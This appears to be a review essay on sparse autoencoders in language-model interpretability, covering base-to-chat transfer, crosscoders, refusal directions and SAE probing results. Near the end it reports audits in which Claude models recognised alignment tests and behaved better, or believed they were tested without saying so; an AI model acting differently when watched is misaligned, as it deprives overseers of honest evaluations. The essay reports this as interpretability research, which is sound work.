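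Google DeepMind was more careful with the chat versions of Gemma 3 than it had been before. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started from the base SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own replies. Kissane's repair was similar, but he used ordinary text. Further training seems the better choice where it is practical, since there is stronger evidence that a base SAE is a good starting point than that it is good enough unchanged.

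### Why does it work?

Kissane and colleagues suggested that base and chat models have very similar residual streams. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea, 2024) found some support for this in models fine-tuned for maths and programming. It compared the activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version on the same text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

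- A version of Mistral-7B trained on maths problems had an average similarity of 0.96 to the base model. The base SAE raised its loss by 0.16, against 0.15 in the base model, though explained variance fell from 68% to 58%.
- A version of Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code had a similarity of only 0.67. The base SAE raised its loss by 4.21, against 0.51 in the base model.

The Python model started from Gemma's chat version, and Kissane and colleagues had already found that base-model SAEs transfer poorly to that version. Two models are also too few to establish that similarity predicts transfer, as Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge. But measuring similarity takes little compute, and it seems a sensible check before reusing an SAE.

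Kissane and his coauthors also compared when each latent activated in the two models. The average correlation was 0.96 in Mistral and 0.39 in Gemma, but about a tenth of Gemma's latents still had correlations above 0.8. So a few latents may keep their meaning even when the SAE as a whole has stopped working, although they thought this might be noise.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) think similarity is only part of the explanation. They tested base SAEs at three depths in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and confirmed that they transfer. Most of the loss in quality came from the change in text. Moving from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones, despite using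 a quarter of the training data.

They then ran identical web text through each base model and its chat version, and kept only the tokens where the cosine similarity was below 0.9. These were 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. If the SAEs worked only because activations were similar, they should do badly here. To check, Galichin and colleagues computed two ratios:

$$\text{explained ratio}=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{x}_{\text{base}}\rVert^2}\qquad\text{intersection ratio}=\frac{|A_{\text{base}}\cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}}\cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

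Here $A$ is the set of latents active in each model. The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. The SAEs activate 100 latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly makes old latents activate in new contexts, which they call feature drift.

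This shows that a base SAE can describe a chat model even where the two models differ, but the evidence for drift is weaker than it looks. Selecting tokens where the models disagree makes a low overlap likely. It also makes the denominator of the explained ratio large, so a value below 1 is not hard to reach. Without the same ratio for tokens where the models agree, it is hard to say how much overlap to expect. Similarity could still explain most of the transfer, because more than 80% of tokens passed the 0.9 threshold.

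Their case study of refusal has similar problems. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they listed the 64 latents that respond most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only 5 latents were on both lists. However, they gave the chat model the requests in its chat template and the base model the requests in a plainer format, so the format may account for some of the difference. The chat model's 64 latents also combined into only a rough copy of its refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.51, and some of what the copy misses may be new in the chat model.

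### How much of a chat model is new?

A crosscoder addresses this question more directly, because it learns one set of latents for both models. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, $\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}$, which are used to reconstruct the activations of the base and chat models respectively. If the base direction has near-zero length, the latent seems to exist only in the chat model.

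Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these "chat-only" latents are not real. The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty that grows with the length of both directions:

$$\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right)$$

If a concept is present but weak in the base model, the crosscoder can lower its loss by setting the concept's base-model direction to zero, which makes the concept look new in the chat model. The crosscoder can also split a concept that both models share into two latents, one for each model.

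Minder and colleagues trained this L1 version on Gemma 2 2B, along with a BatchTopK version that has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. Each had 73,728 latents. The L1 version had 3,176 chat-only latents and 53,569 clearly shared ones, while the BatchTopK version had 134 and 62,373. The drop to 134 is partly due to a strict cutoff, since more of the BatchTopK latents passed their tests for being chat-specific when they compared the top 3,176 from each version.

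They also tested the crosscoder that Kissane had released in October 2024. Of its 16,384 latents, 14,652 were shared and 265 were chat-only. Many of the 265 had the same faults, but some seemed specific to the chat model. Kissane had trained the crosscoder without the chat template, which may be one reason so few latents were chat-only. In the BatchTopK version, 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens.

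These counts fit well with transfer, since most latents are useful in both models, but the few chat-specific ones matter a lot. Minder and colleagues took base-model activations, added the contributions of about 1,600 of the most chat-specific latents, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. Over the first few tokens of a reply, this closed half of the gap between the predictions made from base activations and the chat model's own predictions. These latents are about 2% of the total, so an SAE could miss most of them and still score well on ordinary text.

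Crosscoders can't show whether drift is the right explanation because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that now activates in different places. Lieberum and colleagues had suggested that chat training both changes the weight of old features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. That would explain why base SAEs do better on loss than on explained variance, and it seems the most likely account so far. But the results on early reply tokens suggest that the new features have a larger effect in some places.

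### Base models already refuse

In September 2024, Kissane and colleagues showed that models often refuse harmful requests even without chat training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues had already seen refusals in two other base models, but had not looked at whether the mechanism was the same as in chat models.

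In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training seems to have strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. When Kissane added the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations, the base model refused more than 88% of harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones too. A direction computed from the base model itself had a similar effect.

The 48% depends heavily on the prompt. Several commenters argued that a base model is just predicting what an assistant would say, and that assistants often refuse such requests. In a later check that supports them, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of the requests when the prompt had only "User" and "Assistant" labels, but all of them when it also described a helpful and polite assistant.

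LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while those of its chat version, Vicuna, were long and moralising. Adding LLaMA 1's own refusal direction often made it say that it did not understand the request or could not help. Chat training may have changed refusal more deeply in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models, which could have learned an assistant's style of refusing from ChatGPT transcripts in their training data. But LLaMA 1 is also less capable, which could equally explain why it differs from them.

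## How useful does Kissane think sparse autoencoders are?

By November 2024, Kissane thought an SAE could be useful for a particular subject if researchers trained it on text about that subject. He no longer expected to train one SAE and use it for everything. Other groups have since been more critical. In their tests, SAEs often did worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts the researchers had chosen in advance. SAEs have done better at finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

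### How did his view change during 2024?

Nearly all of Kissane's published opinions on SAEs are in co-authored texts, so they are also the opinions of Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda. In February, the four were optimistic about scaling attention SAEs to larger models because the method had worked on every layer of GPT-2 Small with little adjustment. In the June paper, they and Bloom argued that researchers can use SAEs to explain a model's behaviour in more detail than earlier work had.

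The July post on transfer, which Kissane wrote up, was motivated by a worry that developers fine-tune models so often that training a new SAE for every version would be too expensive. The results were reassuring on this point.

Kissane also wrote *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, the November post, and ran all of its experiments. The work began when Krzyzanowski tried to express a Gemma 2 2B model's refusal direction in the latents of a Gemma Scope SAE and found that it took a great many. Kissane saw the same problem in Qwen. He and his co-authors called this "disappointing", because an SAE is supposed to find meaningful concepts and refusal is an important one. Either the SAE had missed the concepts behind refusal, or it had spread them across many latents.

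### Web text or chat logs?

To test whether the training text caused the problem, Kissane trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens and the same settings. He trained one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. He formatted both datasets with Qwen's chat template, putting each Pile passage where a user's message would go, so the template alone can't explain the results.

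| Training text | Test text | L0 | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| Web text | Chat logs | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| Chat logs | Web text | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| Web text | Web text | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

Each SAE scored better on the kind of text it was trained on. But on chat logs, the web-text SAE scored only moderately worse than the chat SAE, so someone who had only these scores might well have used it.

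Refusal gave a much clearer result. An SAE can rebuild the refusal direction by reconstructing the activations on harmful and harmless requests first and then subtracting one average from the other. Kissane did this with 64 pairs of requests. The SAE's constant bias is the same in both averages and cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}=\sum_i\left(\bar f_i^{\text{harmful}}-\bar f_i^{\text{harmless}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

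where $\bar f_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on each kind of request. A latent that averages 2.0 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones contributes 1.5 units of its direction. The chat-data SAE's version was much closer to the true refusal direction. So was that of a third SAE, which Kissane trained on users' instructions without the replies, using only 100 million tokens.

He then measured how many latents it takes to approximate the true direction. He ranked each SAE's latents by the size of the difference in brackets, kept the top few, and used linear regression to fit a weighted sum of them to the true direction. He needed more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to get a better approximation than a single latent from the chat-data SAE gave.

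The top three latents of each SAE were also very different:

| SAE | Difference | What the latent seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | End of a harmful request |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | End of a harmful request, often a sexual one |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | End of a harmless request |
| Web text | 1.18 | Template markers, often after the assistant's reply |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
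| Web text | −0.84 | End of a harmless request |

These descriptions come from a quick look at each latent's strongest examples, and Kissane warned that they might be flawed. The web-text SAE had one latent related to refusal, but it seemed to represent harm in general and often activated on words like "bomb". The chat-data SAE's best refusal latent also had a stronger causal effect on whether the model refused.

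Kissane attributes this to the web containing plenty of harmful text but few harmful requests to an assistant. An SAE with about 32,000 latents gains little by using one on something so rare. Anthropic researchers had already found that SAEs need to be larger to capture rarer concepts, so a much wider web-text SAE might have done better, though Kissane did not test that.

Other researchers had seen training text affect SAEs in similar ways. Anthropic researchers had added synthetic text about bioweapons to an SAE's training data and got more latents on the subject. Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reported that training on chat logs gave the most useful latents for a chat version of Llama 3.

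### Why does the text matter more than the model?

Kissane trained two more SAEs on Qwen's base model, one on chat logs and one on web text, and tested them on the chat model's refusal direction. The base-model SAE trained on chat logs reconstructed that direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction.

This fits the July result. If a base model and its chat version represent text similarly, it makes little difference which one supplies the activations. The text matters more because it determines which concepts come up often enough for the autoencoder to learn latents for them. Galichin and colleagues later found that the choice of text also matters more than the choice of model for reconstruction in general.

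However, refusal may be a favourable case, because Qwen's base model seems to have already had a refusal mechanism for the SAE to find. A base-model SAE could not learn a concept that appears only after chat training, however much chat text it was trained on.

### What did he conclude?

Kissane and his co-authors were pleased that training on text from the right domain had worked, and they expected it to be a reliable fix for SAEs that fall short. But they were worried because they had hoped to train an SAE once and reuse it for any question, which now seemed "much less likely". To recover some of that generality, they suggested training very wide SAEs on varied text or finding efficient ways to adapt an existing SAE to a new domain.

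In a comment under the post, a reader asked whether a dataset could be too narrow, for instance one containing only refusals. Kissane's reply is one of the few statements on SAEs that he wrote without co-authors. He guessed that an SAE of the same width would have more latents than there were concepts to learn, and that the spare latents would represent niche combinations of concepts.

The L1 penalty could cause this. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1. Two separate latents have a total activation of 2, but one latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to give the same reconstruction. An SAE with spare latents therefore lowers its loss by learning a single latent for the pair, even though separate latents would be easier to understand.

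The post acknowledges the experiment's limits. Kissane used one small model, one SAE design (the plain ReLU version) and one SAE per dataset.

Having only one SAE per dataset matters because training results depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random initialisation. In one case, with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, which makes chance less of a concern for Kissane's comparison. A gap of 32 latents to one is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact figure could easily change with another training run.

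### Can SAEs beat simpler methods?

Kissane mainly compared SAEs with each other. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda and Conmy, tested whether SAEs were better than a method that doesn't use them. They reported the results in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*.

The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The team had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and another 3,850 that differed from the training data. The last set contained new tricks for disguising harmful requests, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The team expected SAEs to do well on this set because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training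 data.

The rival method was a linear probe, which learns a single direction in activation space from labelled examples. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the third. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 latents could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests.

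The team then tried Kissane's remedy. Its original SAEs for the chat model were trained on web text formatted with a chat template, much like his web-text SAE, so it trained them further on conversations. This helped, as he would have predicted, but closed only about half the gap between the best single latent and the probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch did no better than adapting the old ones, which takes much less compute.

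The problem is partly that SAEs lose information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the real activations, and 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. The SAEs may also have lacked clean latents for the relevant concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues thought the cause was probably a mixture of these.

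*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda also co-authored, tested SAE classifiers on 113 tasks, including under conditions meant to favour SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did not consistently beat ordinary ones, a result that defenders of SAEs would find hard to blame on the choice of task. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes these final results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier write-up.

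The comparison between latents and linear probes is less one-sided for concepts that look different from one setting to another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that show whether the model can answer a question. They picked latents using 2,000 examples from one reading-comprehension dataset, where the best latent reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and linear probes about 0.9. On other datasets, both methods were erratic. A few latents matched the probe on similar questions and several did well on equations, but nearly all the latents and probes failed on at least one dataset. The probe, for example, did badly on questions about celebrities.

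There were good latents for some of these other datasets, but they were not the ones selected using the first dataset. Heindrich and colleagues used the same kind of Gemma Scope SAEs that Smith and colleagues later concluded were trained on too little chat data. Better training text might therefore have helped, but it would not obviously have solved the problem of choosing the right latent.

A more basic doubt is whether latents correspond to anything in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data made from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder for SAEs than this synthetic data, but this result and the 30% overlap between training runs together give a strong reason not to treat an SAE's latents as a list of the model's true concepts.

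### Are SAEs better at finding the unexpected?

An SAE can still be useful without giving such a list, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They point out that the main negative results are for tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or make the model express it. There are many other ways to do that. For example, a probe trained on labelled examples can use the full activation, while an SAE discards some of it. Listing candidate concepts is much harder when nobody knows which ones matter, and an SAE suggests candidates automatically.

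Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of which news headlines attract readers. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

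Another example comes from Anthropic's work on how a model writes rhymes. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model had an active latent for "rabbit" before it began the second line, which suggested that it planned the rhyme ahead. The researchers then confirmed this by intervening on the model. (They used a close relative of the SAE, which Peng and colleagues count as the same family.)

In both cases the researchers could check the idea without trusting the latent. Once a latent suggests that headlines about protests get more clicks, anyone can label the headlines and count the clicks. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines would be a poor detector, but it could still suggest a true hypothesis.

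Kissane's attention work fits this description well, since he took hypotheses from the SAEs and tested them by other means. In his refusal experiment, by contrast, he could score the SAEs only because he already had the refusal direction, which anyone can compute without an SAE.

The distinction is not perfect, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge some successes with known concepts. They also note that discovery may not be very valuable to someone who mostly wants to control models. Movva worked on one of their two main examples, so some of their evidence comes from their own results.

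Simpler methods can sometimes make discoveries too. Through an SAE latent for question marks, Smith and colleagues noticed that only the harmless half of their data contained questions, which would have given their probe a shortcut. They called this discovery a real benefit, but Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in other datasets without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. SAEs seem to have an advantage in discovery, though its size depends on what else the researchers could have tried.

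### Where did the leading teams stand in late 2026?

Kissane's former supervisors moved further from SAEs than he had in 2024. After the probing results, the Google DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues, including Conmy, gave up complete reverse-engineering as the team's main goal. They wanted to choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure success on a concrete task.

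Nanda and colleagues thought they had made significant tactical errors in their own SAE research, on which they had spent much of 2024. They had tried to improve reconstruction and sparsity scores without knowing how much a better score mattered. As an example of what to do instead, they gave an Anthropic audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had behaved perfectly in alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition with a direction computed from a single pair of prompts, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this very simple method. Nanda and colleagues still considered SAEs a powerful tool for discovering things nobody had specified in advance.

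Anthropic's interpretability team also shifted towards immediate safety problems. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had historically tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, an approach that includes SAEs. It now puts more effort into catching misbehaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning, and into finding the causes of past incidents.

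In June 2026, a post in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. But SAEs now had an alternative that does a similar job in plain language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This method competes with SAEs at the task they do best, which is finding concepts without the researcher having to name them first.

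In Goodfire's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata questioned whether models need an SAE to untangle them and argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

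*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supported this with experiments on a newer Qwen model. McGrath, who had recommended chat logs for training SAEs two years earlier, co-wrote the paper. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text.

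If these results hold up, they weaken the case for using SAEs on MLP layers. They are less relevant to Kissane's SAEs, because he trained them on attention outputs and the residual stream, while Tigges and colleagues studied only the neurons inside MLPs.
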